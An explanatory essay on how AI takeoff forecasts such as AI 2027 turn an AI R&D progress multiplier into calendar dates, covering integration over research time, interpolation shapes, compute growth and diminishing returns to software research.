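# How forecasts turn a rising AI R&D progress multiplier into dates and amounts of algorithmic progress

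## What the progress multiplier measures and why it must be added up over time

An AI R&D progress multiplier is the ratio of how fast a company improves its AI software with the help of AI systems to how fast it would do so with people alone. At a multiplier of 3, one week of work with AI brings as much improvement as three weeks without it. Forecasters care about the multiplier because AI companies now hand a large part of this research to their own models. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite Anthropic's report that the AI-written share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. If each model shortens the work on the next, a forecast that assumes the old pace will date future capabilities too late, by an amount that depends on the multiplier and how it rises.

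The multiplier is central to AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors released in April 2025. The scenario follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, from unreliable AI assistants to artificial superintelligence in under three years. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) sets out the calculation behind the later, faster part of that story.

### Algorithmic progress, software efficiency and effective compute

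A developer can build a more capable model by using more computing power ("compute") or by getting more out of the same amount. The second is called algorithmic progress, or software progress. Examples include the move to the Transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, and the first models that reason at length before they answer. Better training data also counts, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) argues that data may account for most of the gain, which makes "algorithmic" a slightly misleading word.

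Software efficiency, written S, is measured by how much compute the old methods would need to match a model that uses the new ones. If they would need twice as much, S has doubled. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by S. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gave an example in an August 2025 forecasting survey. If a later model uses twice the compute of an earlier one, and its algorithms need only half the compute for the same performance, effective compute has gone up fourfold, with a factor of two from the added compute and a factor of two from S.

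Epoch AI's best guess is that S grows about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent range from twofold to fiftyfold. The value of S can also vary with the measure of capability used to judge that two models perform equally well. The gain can depend on scale too. In one experiment that Epoch AI discusses, a modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at a very small training budget and 26 times as efficient at a budget thirty times larger. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats compute and algorithmic efficiency as interchangeable inputs to capability, and notes that the equivalence fails if algorithms improve faster at large scale than at small. The forecasts mostly use S as a single number, so their results are subject to this uncertainty even before they account for what AI help adds.

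### How AI 2027 defines the multiplier

Kokotajlo and Lifland define the progress multiplier, M, by comparing how fast the leading AI project would make algorithmic progress if it used AI to speed up its research as usual and if it could not. M is the number of weeks the project would need without AI to match one week of progress with it. In both cases, the project may not scale up its compute by more than a trivial amount, because M should measure only improvements in software.

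The project without AI help is the human-only baseline. The forecasters fix the rules for its staff and compute in advance. Its researchers can run experiments on AI models and use them in a fixed role in the training process, such as generating synthetic data, but they cannot use AI models to choose experiments, write experiment code or improve the training process.

The progress multiplier, M, covers the whole research process, including time spent waiting for experiments to finish. In AI 2027, OpenBrain reaches an M of 1.5 in early 2026, so a week of research with AI produces as much progress as a week and a half without it. The AI Futures Project, which maintains these forecasts, now calls M "AI software R&D uplift".

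M measures speed relative to ordinary human research, so the rate of improvement in S can change even while M stays constant. If human research has been halving the cost of training a given model every year and M then jumps to 100, the cost at first halves every 3.65 days. But if human researchers would have hit hard limits after five to ten more years, the AI-assisted project hits the same limits after 18.25 to 36.5 days. Kokotajlo and Lifland left diminishing returns out of M so that they could handle them separately, but shortages of compute for experiments do lower M.

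M also leaves out growth in training compute, so it overstates the speed-up in AI progress as a whole. AI 2027 attributes about half of current AI progress to algorithms. If compute keeps growing at the same rate, that split means an M of 5 makes overall progress three times as fast, because half of it goes five times as fast and the other half does not change. METR used a threefold speed-up as the threshold in its survey, where it asked whether a year's worth of growth in effective compute at the 2018–2024 pace would start to take four months. That threshold therefore corresponds to an M of about 5 rather than 3.

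### The four milestones

The takeoff forecast attaches values of M to four imagined AI systems.

- A **superhuman coder (SC)** does the coding in AI research as well as the company's best engineer but 30 times faster, and cheaply enough that the company can run 30 times as many agents as it has human researchers.
- A **superhuman AI researcher (SAR)** does the same for the whole of AI research, including research taste, the skill of choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results.
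- A **superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR)** exceeds the company's best human researcher by twice the margin, on a logarithmic scale, by which that person exceeds the company's median researcher.
- An **artificial superintelligence (ASI)** has a comparable lead over the best human professionals in every cognitive task.

The assigned multipliers climb from 5 for the SC to 2,000 for the ASI.

### Faster coding and more labour are not the same as faster progress

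The superhuman coder has an M of only 5 because coding is just one part of AI R&D. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that it would speed up coding about a hundredfold. A thirtyfold speedup is part of the definition, and the rest comes from having so many copies, each as good as the best human engineer. But research also requires deciding what to test, running the experiment on a limited stock of chips, and working out what the result means.

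Suppose coding takes 50 hours out of every 100 in this loop and nothing else changes. Speeding up coding a hundredfold cuts those 50 hours to half an hour, so the loop takes 50.5 hours and research goes almost twice as fast. Under Amdahl's law, the part of a process that isn't sped up limits the gain for the whole. The forecast's figure of 5 is therefore higher than this simple calculation gives.

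The speedup comes from people rearranging their research around nearly instant code. At present a company spreads its chips over many teams, partly because a single team would leave them idle while it wrote its next program. With instant code, the most important team could use all the chips for a while, which Kokotajlo and Lifland guess would speed up progress by a factor of 1.5 to 3. Researchers could also redesign experiments to run at smaller scale (1.2 to 2), catch bugs beforehand and stop failed runs early (another 1.2 to 2), and test more things in each run (1.1 to 1.5). Copies of one model share the same blind spots, which might multiply the total by 0.8 to 1. The product of these factors is 5.8, with a 90 per cent range of 3.4 to 10, and Kokotajlo and Lifland use 5 in their forecast.

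All of these factors are guesses, as Kokotajlo and Lifland say. A similar list for the superhuman AI researcher gave a multiplier of 417, which they thought too high and replaced with 25. That should lower confidence in the method, and the 5 is probably best read as a judgement informed by some arithmetic. They also argue that Amdahl's law does not cap M in general, because an AI with better research taste gets more out of each experiment even if no step goes any faster. The argument seems right, but it applies more to the later milestones than to the superhuman coder, whose main strength is carrying out experiments that somebody else chose.

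More research labour doesn't translate directly into progress either. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* counts AI labour as a number of effective researchers, which is the compute that runs the AI systems multiplied by a factor for their quality. Doubling that number doubles one input to research, but the new researchers share the same supply of chips for experiments and, as Chan and colleagues point out, may duplicate one another's work.

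Kokotajlo and Lifland give a rough idea of the size of the loss. Imagine that every researcher at the company thinks and works 30 times faster while the chips stay the same. Each then has a thirtieth of the compute per hour of their own sped-up time. From small informal polls, the forecasters guess that a tenth of the compute would leave researchers at 40 per cent of their normal pace, and they extrapolate to 22 per cent for a thirtieth. Thirty times 22 per cent is about 7, so a thirtyfold gain in working speed becomes a sevenfold gain in progress. (The formula in their footnote really gives 26 per cent, which would make it nearly 8. Given the polls behind it, the difference hardly matters.)

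Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR giving his own view, did a similar calculation with actual company data. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, and that AI helps with nothing else. In the standard economic model he starts from, each researcher's output then rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8. Progress also depends on compute, so he used a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, which raises the gain in labour to the power 0.55. This gave an R&D speed-up of about 1.8 times.

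The 8 may be too high, because AI-written code tends to be longer for the same function and people ask for programs that they would never have bothered to write by hand. If AI code is 1.83 times as long, Kwa's more cautious model puts the gain per researcher at around 2. But he sets AI's help with thinking, reading and planning to zero, and any such help would raise the estimate. METR (2026) ran into the same difficulty in a survey of AI use, and asked people separately about speed (how much less time their tasks take) and value (how much more useful their output is). Someone who finishes twice as many tasks has not doubled the value of their work if half of them were barely worth doing. M is closer to value than to speed, and it is harder to observe than either because nobody can see how much the same company would have done in the same year without AI.

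### From a speed to a distance

Even a perfect measurement of M would not give a date. M is a speed, like the reading on a speedometer, and a forecast needs either the distance covered by some date or the date of arrival at some point. The natural unit of distance here is human-only research time, written τ (tau): the time the human-only baseline would need to make a given amount of progress. Calendar time, t, is time as it actually passes. The definition of M ties the two together:

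$$\frac{d\tau}{dt} = M(t)$$

In each short stretch of calendar time, the project covers M times as much human-only research time. The total by some later time T is the sum over all such stretches:

$$\tau(T) = \int_0^T M(t)\,dt$$

With a constant M this is plain multiplication. At ten times the normal pace, as Chan and colleagues note, a year's progress takes about five weeks. With a changing M one has to add up the pieces. Take a project that spends six months at a multiplier of 2 and the next six at a multiplier of 6:

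$$\tau = 0.5 \times 2 + 0.5 \times 6 = 1 + 3 = 4 \text{ years}$$

The project has done four human-only years of research in one calendar year. Applying December's multiplier to the whole year would have given six years, and applying January's would have given two.

The same sum gives arrival dates. If the human-only research time between two milestones, H, is two and a half years, the project covers one year of it in the first six months, at a multiplier of 2. The remaining year and a half takes three months at a multiplier of 6, so the project reaches the second milestone after nine months. If the fast half-year had come first, it would have arrived after five months. Both orders add up to four years of progress by December, but the arrival date depends on when the fast half-year comes, so a forecast needs the whole path of M.

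This example took the path of M as given, but a forecaster has to derive it, and three things make that difficult. First, progress raises M, because the research that M speeds up produces the AI systems that determine the next M. Second, further gains in S get harder to find, so a human-only year late in the process may improve S much less than one near the start, and τ alone does not show this. Third, the human-only comparison changes over time, because the imagined project hires people and buys chips as the years pass, while the real companies it might be checked against use more and more AI. The AI Futures Project used the present pace of progress as the human-only pace for a while, but stopped in August 2026 because it estimated that AI was already speeding up the work.

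## Converting human-only research time into calendar time

Once a forecaster has a path for the multiplier M, the next step depends on whether that path gives M by date or by the project's progress so far.

If it gives M by date, the research covered is the sum of M over calendar time, τ = ∫M dt, as before.

AI 2027 gives values for OpenBrain's AI R&D progress multiplier, M, in its early chapters. M is 1.5 in early 2026. By January 2027, the latest version of Agent-1, the company's first research model, could double the pace of algorithmic progress, and its successor, Agent-2, triples it. If M rose in a straight line from 1.5 to 2 over 2026, OpenBrain did 1.75 human-only years of research that year. This is the average of the first and last multipliers, which gives the exact answer when M rises at a constant rate in calendar time.

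Forecasters seldom know M by date, though, because M depends on how much research the project has already done. It is easier to guess that M will be 5 when the project has a superhuman coder and 25 when it has a superhuman AI researcher, whenever those arrive. M is then a function of τ. Since dτ/dt = M, each human-only week takes 1/M of a calendar week, and the calendar time for a gap of size H is

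$$T = \int_0^H \frac{d\tau}{M(\tau)}$$

When M is given as a function of research completed, averaging its starting and ending values gives the wrong calendar time. Suppose M rises from 5 to 25 over a gap of four human-only years. The average is 15, which implies 4/15 = 0.27 years, or a little over three months. But if M is 5 for the first two human-only years and 25 for the last two, the first half takes 2/5 = 0.4 years and the second takes 2/25 = 0.08. The whole gap then takes 0.48 years, for an effective multiplier of 8.3. This is well below 15 because the project does the same amount of research at each speed but spends five times as long at the slower one. Averaging 1/M over the research and multiplying by four human-only years gives the correct 0.48 years.

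### AI 2027's procedure

Kokotajlo and Lifland apply the second integral to each gap between their milestones. They first estimate H, assuming that the number of researchers and the stock of hardware stay fixed and that no training run is larger than the one that produced the superhuman coder. Then they assign a multiplier to each of the two milestones and interpolate between the multipliers. Finally, they simulate many values of H and convert each into calendar time.

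For the first gap, from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher, they consider four cases:

- There is a 15 per cent chance that the first superhuman coder can already do the whole of AI research, so H is zero.
- There is a 25 per cent chance that it lacks some skills and people only have to build new training environments to teach them. That would take about two years.
- There is a 30 per cent chance that those environments also need much more compute, so algorithms have to improve before the training is affordable. That would take about five years.
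- There is a 30 per cent chance that the obstacle is scientific, such as a need for methods that learn from less data. That would also take about five years.

The forecast approximates the last three cases with one lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) with a median of four years and an 80 per cent range of 1.5 to 10 years. For the second and third gaps, it uses a formula for diminishing returns, which gives medians of 19 and 95 years.

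Their interpolation is exponential, which means that M rises by the same percentage with each equal step of progress:

$$M(\tau) = M_0\left(\frac{M_1}{M_0}\right)^{\tau/H}$$

M₀ is the multiplier at the start of the gap and M₁ is the multiplier at the end. If the multiplier M rises from 5 to 25, it is √(5 × 25), or about 11.2, when half the research is done, whereas linear interpolation would give 15.

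No simulation is needed for a single value of H. Putting this M into the integral gives

$$T = \frac{1}{M_0}\int_0^H \left(\frac{M_1}{M_0}\right)^{-\tau/H} d\tau$$

The expression under the integral shrinks exponentially, at a rate of ln(M₁/M₀)/H per human-only year. The integral of a shrinking exponential is its starting value minus its final value, divided by that rate. The starting value is 1 and the final value is M₀/M₁, so

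$$T = H\,\frac{1/M_0 - 1/M_1}{\ln(M_1/M_0)}$$

For the first gap, the formula gives 4 × (0.2 − 0.04)/1.609, or 0.40 years. The table compares the formula's results for all three gaps with the ones Kokotajlo and Lifland published. The last column shows the effective multiplier over the whole gap, which is H divided by the calculated time.

| Gap | H, median (years) | M at start and end | T from the formula (years) | T as published (years) | Effective multiplier |
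|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 4 | 5 to 25 | 0.40 | 0.3 | 10 |
| SAR to SIAR | 19 | 25 to 250 | 0.30 | 0.3 | 64 |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 | 0.16 | about 590 |

The formula reproduces the second and third results because the simulation varies H but holds the multipliers fixed (Kokotajlo and Lifland say they had no time to model uncertainty in M). For each gap, T is therefore H times a constant, so putting the median H into the formula gives the median T.

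The first result differs because of the 15 per cent chance that H is zero. Out of 100 simulated runs, about 15 cross the gap instantly, so the median run is about the 35th fastest of the other 85, at the 41st percentile of the lognormal distribution. H is about 3.4 years there, which the formula converts to 0.34 calendar years, matching the published 0.3 after rounding. The 90th percentile of all runs corresponds to an H of about 9.6 years, or 0.96 calendar years, close to the published 0.95.

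Kokotajlo and Lifland give an 80 per cent range of 0.04 to 56 years for the second gap, but the 56 is probably a misprint for 5.6. Their range for H is 2.3 to 380 years, which converts to 0.04 to 5.9 years. Their projected dates also suggest a shorter gap, since the range for reaching the superintelligent AI researcher ends in 2034.

The three median gaps add up to 118 years of human-only research, which the formula converts to about ten months of calendar time. The published median for the whole period is longer, at 13 months (March 2027 to April 2028). The median of the total tends to exceed the sum of the medians because each gap can take far longer than its median but only a little less.

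FutureSearch, a forecasting company that Kokotajlo and Lifland asked for separate estimates, predicted slower progress. It expected the second gap to require only 11.5 human-only years of work, compared with Kokotajlo and Lifland's 19. At their multipliers of 25 to 250, 11.5 years of work would take about two months, but FutureSearch expected it to take a year. That implies an effective multiplier of roughly 11 or 12, less than half their starting value of 25. Comparing medians is rough, but the disagreement seems to be mostly about how much AI will speed up research, since FutureSearch thought there was less research to do.

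### Most of the time goes on the first half

Under exponential interpolation, the first half of the progress in the first gap, during which M rises from 5 to 11.2, takes 0.27 of the 0.40 years, or about 69 per cent of the calendar time. The second half, during which M rises from 11.2 to 25, takes 0.12 years. The first half takes a larger share of the time in later gaps, where M grows by a larger factor. In the second gap, it takes 76 per cent.

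The length of a gap therefore depends more on the starting multiplier than on the final one. Doubling the superhuman coder's multiplier from 5 to 10 would cut the first gap from 0.40 to 0.26 years, while doubling the superhuman AI researcher's from 25 to 50 would cut it only to 0.31. If the superhuman AI researcher's multiplier were 417, an estimate Kokotajlo and Lifland rejected as too high, the first gap would still take 0.18 years, although the next gap would be much shorter.

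A forecast that converts human-only research time into calendar time depends heavily on the modest multipliers at the beginning, so the details of superintelligence alone don't settle the date. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which replaced both of the AI 2027 models that December, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its predecessor did. It attributes a significant part of the difference to lower estimates of how much AI speeds up research before full automation.

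### A different interpolation

Kokotajlo and Lifland don't give a detailed argument for the exponential shape. A simple alternative is to let M rise in a straight line with progress:

$$M(\tau) = M_0 + (M_1 - M_0)\frac{\tau}{H}$$

The integral then gives

$$T = H\,\frac{\ln(M_1/M_0)}{M_1 - M_0}$$

For the first gap, this is 4 × 1.609/20, or 0.32 years, about a month less than before. A multiplier that rises in a straight line is higher at every point between the two ends, so progress is faster throughout.

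A straight line in progress isn't a straight line in calendar time. Each human-only year adds 20/4 = 5 to the multiplier, and the project covers M human-only years per calendar year. So M grows at a rate of

$$\frac{dM}{dt} = \frac{M_1 - M_0}{H}\,M = 5M$$

When M rises in a straight line with progress, its growth rate in calendar time is proportional to M, so it grows exponentially, doubling about every seven weeks. With Kokotajlo and Lifland's exponential interpolation over progress, M rises faster than exponentially in calendar time, but starts more slowly. By the halfway date of the first gap it has reached only 8.3, compared with 11.2 under the straight line, and it makes up the difference in the second half.

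The takeoff forecast's simulation must have interpolated the multiplier over progress, although its text describes the interpolation as "over time". If M had grown exponentially over calendar time, the second and third gaps would have taken 0.19 and 0.11 years, but the published figures are 0.3 and 0.16. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the companion forecast of when the superhuman coder arrives, explicitly lets the rate of progress rise exponentially with the share of the total gap that AI has crossed.

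For the first gap, the choice between the two interpolation shapes matters much less than the uncertainty in H. The 80 per cent range for H, 1.5 to 10 human-only years, corresponds to 0.15 to 0.99 calendar years under exponential interpolation. For the second gap, the choice matters more, cutting the calendar time by about a third, but this effect is still small compared with the range for H, which spans a factor of more than 100.

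### Adding the growth of compute

All of these figures are calculated with compute held fixed. That is a reasonable simplification for a takeoff of about a year, but a forecast that starts today has to include the new chips that companies will install.

Effective compute is the product of training compute and S. The model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) starts from the same product. The percentage growth rates of training compute and S therefore add (strictly, the growth rates of their logarithms). When the two contribute equally, an M of 5 makes overall progress three times as fast rather than five. For example, if each normally doubles in a year, AI raises the number of software doublings from one to five while compute still doubles once, for a total of six doublings instead of two.

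In general, if software provides a share s of ordinary progress and AI doesn't speed up the growth of compute, the overall speed-up V is

$$V = sM + (1 - s)$$

When s is one half, V is 13 for an M of 25 and 125.5 for an M of 250. At high multipliers, compute adds little to V, so V is close to half of M.

Kokotajlo and Lifland used this approximation in reverse for one of their estimates of the superhuman AI researcher's multiplier. An earlier survey had asked five current or former employees of frontier AI companies how much overall progress would speed up if they had 30 AI copies of each colleague, all working 30 times as fast, while compute kept growing as usual. Their answers centred on 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled this to get the speed-up in software alone, then multiplied by 2.5 because every superhuman AI researcher matches the company's best person. The exact formula gives a software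 multiplier of 9 rather than 10, but this difference matters little when the estimate is based on five people's answers.

### How the timelines code combined the two

The takeoff forecast measures distance in years of human-only software research. In the timelines forecast, Lifland and Jurkovic measure it in "2024-months". One 2024-month is the amount of overall AI progress, from software and compute together, made in a month of 2024. They assume that software contributed half of that progress. Because the gap is in 2024-months, they have to divide it by V to get calendar time.

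The original simulation code does this one day at a time. Each day, it calculates the rate of algorithmic progress from the share of the gap already crossed, averages that rate with the rate of compute growth, and moves the project forward by the result, until the project has crossed the whole gap. The rate of compute growth stays at 1, its 2024 pace, however much AI speeds up software progress. So the code uses the formula for V with s = 1/2.

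The model that Jurkovic and Lifland describe in most detail starts when AI matches the best human experts on RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks. The remaining gaps include learning to do longer tasks, handling large codebases, working without test scores as a guide, and becoming much cheaper and faster. Jurkovic's median estimates for these gaps add up to about 33 months at the 2024 pace of progress. He expects algorithmic progress at the start to be 5 to 60 per cent faster than in 2024, and this example uses 17 per cent, the geometric mean of that range. By the end, when AI has become a superhuman coder, the multiplier is 5.5.

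Those 33 months would take about 14 if AI sped up all progress by M, but they take about 19 if compute growth stays at its normal pace. Using M where V belongs would therefore shorten the wait by about a quarter. Neither figure is Jurkovic's forecast, because both use the interpolation that the code ran, which mistakenly set the intermediate multipliers too high, and because the full simulation draws each gap from a wide distribution.

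For the takeoff, the same correction makes little difference and goes the other way. The takeoff forecast has no compute growth at all, so adding it speeds things up. If software and compute contribute equally to ordinary progress, each calendar year of normal compute growth is worth one extra human-only year of software research. The project then covers M + 1 years of research per calendar year, and the first gap takes 0.36 years instead of 0.40. The second gap barely changes, because adding 1 to a multiplier between 25 and 250 has almost no effect. (This leaves out any increase in M from having more chips for experiments.)

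Lifland and Jurkovic also assume that the ordinary pace falls. They halve the rate of compute growth from 2029 because they expect companies to struggle to keep raising their spending so fast without a superhuman coder. With M at 5, that lowers the overall rate from 3 to 2.75. From about 2028 they also halve the contribution of human researchers, because the research workforce will grow more slowly. If AI multiplies what people do, the software rate should fall from 5 to 2.5. If AI work adds to human work, the rate should fall only to 4.5. The code takes the geometric mean of the two, about 3.4. With both slowdowns, the overall rate is about 1.9.

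The one-half share is a rough figure. Scott Alexander, a co-author of AI 2027, also uses it in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, where he attributes about half of the scaling of AI since 2020 to algorithmic progress. In May 2025 Lifland raised the starting share to 55 per cent, so that an M of 5 gives an overall speed-up of 3.2. The higher share made the median date for the superhuman coder one month earlier in one of his two models and three months earlier in the other. Treating the share as uncertain made the date later by a similar amount.

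A more serious weakness is that the simple average treats software and compute as separate sources of progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* instead models the rate of algorithmic progress as depending on how much compute developers use for experiments. If so, a slowdown in compute would reduce progress from both sources. In the original timelines code, the 2029 slowdown affects only progress from compute, so the code probably understates how much a chip shortage would slow overall progress.

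Lifland's May 2025 update partly addressed this by combining labour and compute into research effort, applying the multiplier to that effort, and assuming that each doubling of the total effort to date brings the same amount of progress. The change delayed the median forecast date for a superhuman coder by 13 months in one model and 8 in the other, more than any other revision in the update.

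## Diminishing returns: why doubling research speed does not double growth for good

Lifland's May 2025 assumption, that each doubling of the total research effort to date brings the same amount of progress, is a standard one in the economics of innovation. It follows from a law that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research produces new ideas. For AI software it reads

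$$\frac{dS}{dt} = k\,S^{1-\beta}R$$

S is software efficiency, R is research effort (the combined flow of labour, experiments and judgement) and k is a constant that sets the units. Dividing both sides by S turns this into a growth rate:

$$\frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt} = k\,R\,S^{-\beta}$$

At any given S, growth is proportional to research effort, R, so a project that doubles its effort doubles its growth rate at that moment. But because of β, the diminishing-returns exponent, each further percentage gain in S takes more effort as S rises. Once S has doubled, keeping it growing at the same percentage rate takes twice as much effort if β is 1, and about 1.4 times as much if β is 0.5. Doubling effort would double growth permanently only if β were zero.

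### From research effort to software efficiency

To find S at a later date, move every S to the left-hand side, which gives S^(β−1) dS = kR dt, and integrate:

$$S(T)^\beta = S(0)^\beta + \beta k\int_0^T R\,dt$$

The starting term, S(0)^β, represents the research that people did before the clock started. Writing Q for all the effort to date, including that earlier research, gives

$$S = (\beta k Q)^{1/\beta}$$

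S therefore depends on how much research the project has done in total, regardless of how fast it was done. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland calls this total the research stock. To raise S tenfold, the project must multiply its research stock by 10^β, which is about 3.2 if β is 0.5, 10 if β is 1, and 100 if β is 2.

The returns to software R&D, r, express the same thing the other way up. They are the number of doublings of S that come from one doubling of cumulative research effort, which is 1/β when R measures effort directly. Usually nobody can measure R directly, though, and researchers count inputs such as staff instead. Twice the staff may produce less than twice the effort, which Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* calls the "stepping on toes" effect. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards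 a Singularity?* allows for it by replacing R with E^λ, where E is the input and λ is usually below 1. Then

$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}$$

If λ and β are both 0.5, doubling the staff multiplies research effort by only 1.4, and r is 1 rather than 2.

When inputs have grown at a steady rate for a long time, r is roughly the growth rate of S divided by the growth rate of inputs. The Stockfish chess engine has unusually good data for estimating r because its developers record how many tests they run on proposed changes and how much each change improves play. Epoch AI estimates r at about 0.83 for Stockfish, so doubling the cumulative effort makes the engine about 1.8 times as efficient. There is less evidence for AI software, and researchers disagree about whether r exceeds 1.

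Kwa uses the same law in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), with β from 0.3 to 1. Raising β is one of the two changes that delay his forecast most, but setting it to 0.9 moves the forecast only to 2034, because compute and automation keep raising R even as ideas get harder to find.

### A permanent multiplier of 2

The original AI 2027 timelines model left out β. If AI doubled the speed of software research and the multiplier then stayed at 2, the model had S growing twice as fast forever. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project said it hadn't noticed this assumption and had corrected it, which is one reason its newer forecast dates are later. On AXRP, Lifland says the original reasoning simply took a doubled uplift to mean doubled software progress.

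An example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose human research effort has been growing for a long time at a continuous rate of 50 per cent a year (about 65 per cent from one year to the next), and AI doubles it from today on. Call today's human effort 1, so that human effort after t years is e^(t/2). All the effort before today then adds up to 2, the equivalent of two years at today's level. From today the project puts in 2e^(t/2), and its research stock is

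$$Q(t) = 2 + \int_0^t 2e^{s/2}\,ds = 4e^{t/2} - 2$$

The growth rate of S is R/(βQ). Before today it was 0.5/β. Dividing the new rate by the old one gives

$$\frac{\text{new growth rate}}{\text{old growth rate}} = \frac{2}{2 - e^{-t/2}}$$

β has cancelled, so the answer is the same for any positive value of it. The table also shows how far the project is ahead of where it would have been without AI, with its human effort growing as usual.

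| Years after the doubling | Growth of S relative to its old rate | Lead, corrected | Lead in the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | none | none |
| 1 | 1.44 | 8 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 1.23 | 12 months | 24 months |
| 4 | 1.07 | 15 months | 48 months |

The extra growth has almost disappeared after four years, although AI is still doubling the research effort. But S stays higher than it would have been without AI. If β is 0.5, S rises about 55-fold over the four years without AI and about 190-fold with it. Under the original model's assumption, S would rise nearly 3,000-fold with AI.

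The lead never exceeds 17 months, which is how long human effort takes to double at this rate. After that long, the project without AI would have had twice the effort anyway. A permanent multiplier of 5 would give a lead of at most 3.2 years. In general, the maximum lead from a constant multiplier M is ln(M)/g, where g is the continuous growth rate of ordinary effort, so the same multiplier gives a smaller lead in a field whose staff and compute are already growing quickly.

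Ordinary growth in effort can't sustain the extra speed because it is already needed to maintain the old trend as research gets harder. To keep S growing at exactly twice its old rate, the multiplier M would have to keep rising, from 2 today to 3.3 after one year, 5.4 after two and 14.8 after four. So a forecast in which growth stays high needs a reason for M to keep rising after the initial jump.

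M is still 2, because at every moment the project moves twice as fast as its people could without AI *from the same S*. The growth rate in the table is relative to the old trend, which at any given date has a lower S and easier problems left to solve.

The original timelines model mixed up the two comparisons. It measured the remaining distance in 2024-months, or months of software progress at the 2024 pace, and divided that distance by a speed that included M. Making one 2024-month of progress takes more research several years later than it did in 2024, and the model did not add that extra research.

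### Putting the difficulty into the length of the gap

AI 2027's takeoff forecast doesn't have this problem, because it allows for diminishing returns in H, the human-only research time for each gap, which includes the extra time people need once the easy ideas are gone. H and M refer to the same stage of research, so dividing H by M is valid.

Kokotajlo and Lifland relied on intuition to account for the growing difficulty between the superhuman coder and the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), but calculated it between the SAR and the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR). They started from an AI only as good as the company's median researcher, and guessed that reaching that point would take about ten years of research at the 2025 level. Getting from there to a SAR would take people another five years. The research stock therefore grows from 10 to 15, a factor of 1.5, or log₂1.5 = 0.585 doublings.

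By definition, the step from SAR to SIAR is twice as large as the step from the median researcher to the SAR, on a logarithmic scale of skill. If each doubling of the stock multiplies the value of the AI's labour by a constant factor, twice the step takes twice as many doublings. The stock has to grow by another 1.17 doublings, starting from 15:

$$H = 15\cdot 2^{\,2\log_2 1.5} - 15 = 15\times 2.25 - 15 = 18.75 \approx 19 \text{ years}$$

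(Two to the power of 2·log₂1.5 is just 1.5 squared.) Without diminishing returns, a step twice as large would have taken ten years.

The answer is very sensitive to the five-year guess. If people needed ten years to get from the median researcher to the SAR, the stock would double from 10 to 20, and the next gap would take 20 × 4 − 20 = 60 years. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80 per cent range for that guess is one to 25 years, for which the formula gives 2.3 and 394 years. This explains almost all of the range they published for H, 2.3 to 380 years. Most of the uncertainty about a superintelligent researcher in this part of the forecast therefore comes from the much earlier and more ordinary step from the median researcher to the SAR.

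The gap also depends on the ten-year starting stock, which they describe as a quick estimate. With a stock of 20 years the gap would be 14 years, and with a stock of five it would be 30. The units also seem mismatched, since the ten years are at 2025 staffing and the five are at 2027 staffing. If the company had twice as many researchers by 2027, those five years would add 10 to the stock rather than 5, and the same method would give a gap of 30 years with the larger staff.

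Kokotajlo and Lifland apply the formula again to the last gap, from SIAR to artificial superintelligence, which they treat as one and a half times the size of the previous one. The stock starts at 33.75 and has to grow by a factor of 2.25^1.5, or about 3.4, which takes 80 years. Their simulation gives a median of 95 years because it draws both the size of the gap and the earlier research times from wide distributions.

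### What the same figures imply about r

Kokotajlo and Lifland also use these numbers to work out an r. They had asked eight current or former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go at a company where everyone was as good as the best person than at one where everyone was as good as the median. The median answer was 6.25, and for this calculation they use a gain of about 5, which is log₂5 = 2.32 doublings. Since it takes 0.585 doublings of research effort to get it,

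$$r \approx \frac{2.32}{0.585} \approx 4$$

In the slower case, where the step takes ten years and one full doubling of effort, r is about 2.3.

This r measures doublings of the *value of AI labour*, whereas the r in the Jones law measures doublings of S. The first r depends on both how much S rises with research and how much better AI gets at research as S rises, so a value of 4 doesn't mean that doubling the research stock makes software sixteen times as efficient.

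The distinction is part of a disagreement with Tom Davidson, whose 2023 takeoff report put r at about 2 and who later estimated 1.2. Davidson mainly asks how much less compute new algorithms need to match an old model, while Kokotajlo and Lifland want to ask how much more compute the old algorithms would need to match a new model. The second number could be far larger, because some old methods might never match the new model at any scale. Davidson doubles r to allow for gains in capability at fixed compute, but Kokotajlo and Lifland think this is too little. Their argument is reasonable, but the number is hard to measure because nobody can train an old design at the enormous scale required.

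The forecast's own multipliers suggest an r below 4. Over the SAR-to-SIAR gap, M rises from 25 to 250, or 3.32 doublings, while the research stock grows by 1.17 doublings, so r is about 2.8. The figures differ because Kokotajlo and Lifland base the 250 on a survey answer of 3.25 for research taste alone, rather than on the gain for research as a whole. They expect hands-on engineering to matter less by then.

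### Counting diminishing returns once

A forecaster who has already included diminishing returns in H would count them twice by also lowering M because ideas are getting harder to find. If M is held at 25 throughout the SAR-to-SIAR gap for simplicity, the gap's 18.75 human-only years take nine months. The research stock grows by a factor of 2.25 over the gap, so the same effort raises S by a percentage 2.25 times smaller at the end than at the start. If the forecaster also cut M in step with that decline, from 25 to 11, the gap would take about 15 months. Leaving out diminishing returns altogether would mean ten human-only years at a multiplier of 25, or about five months.

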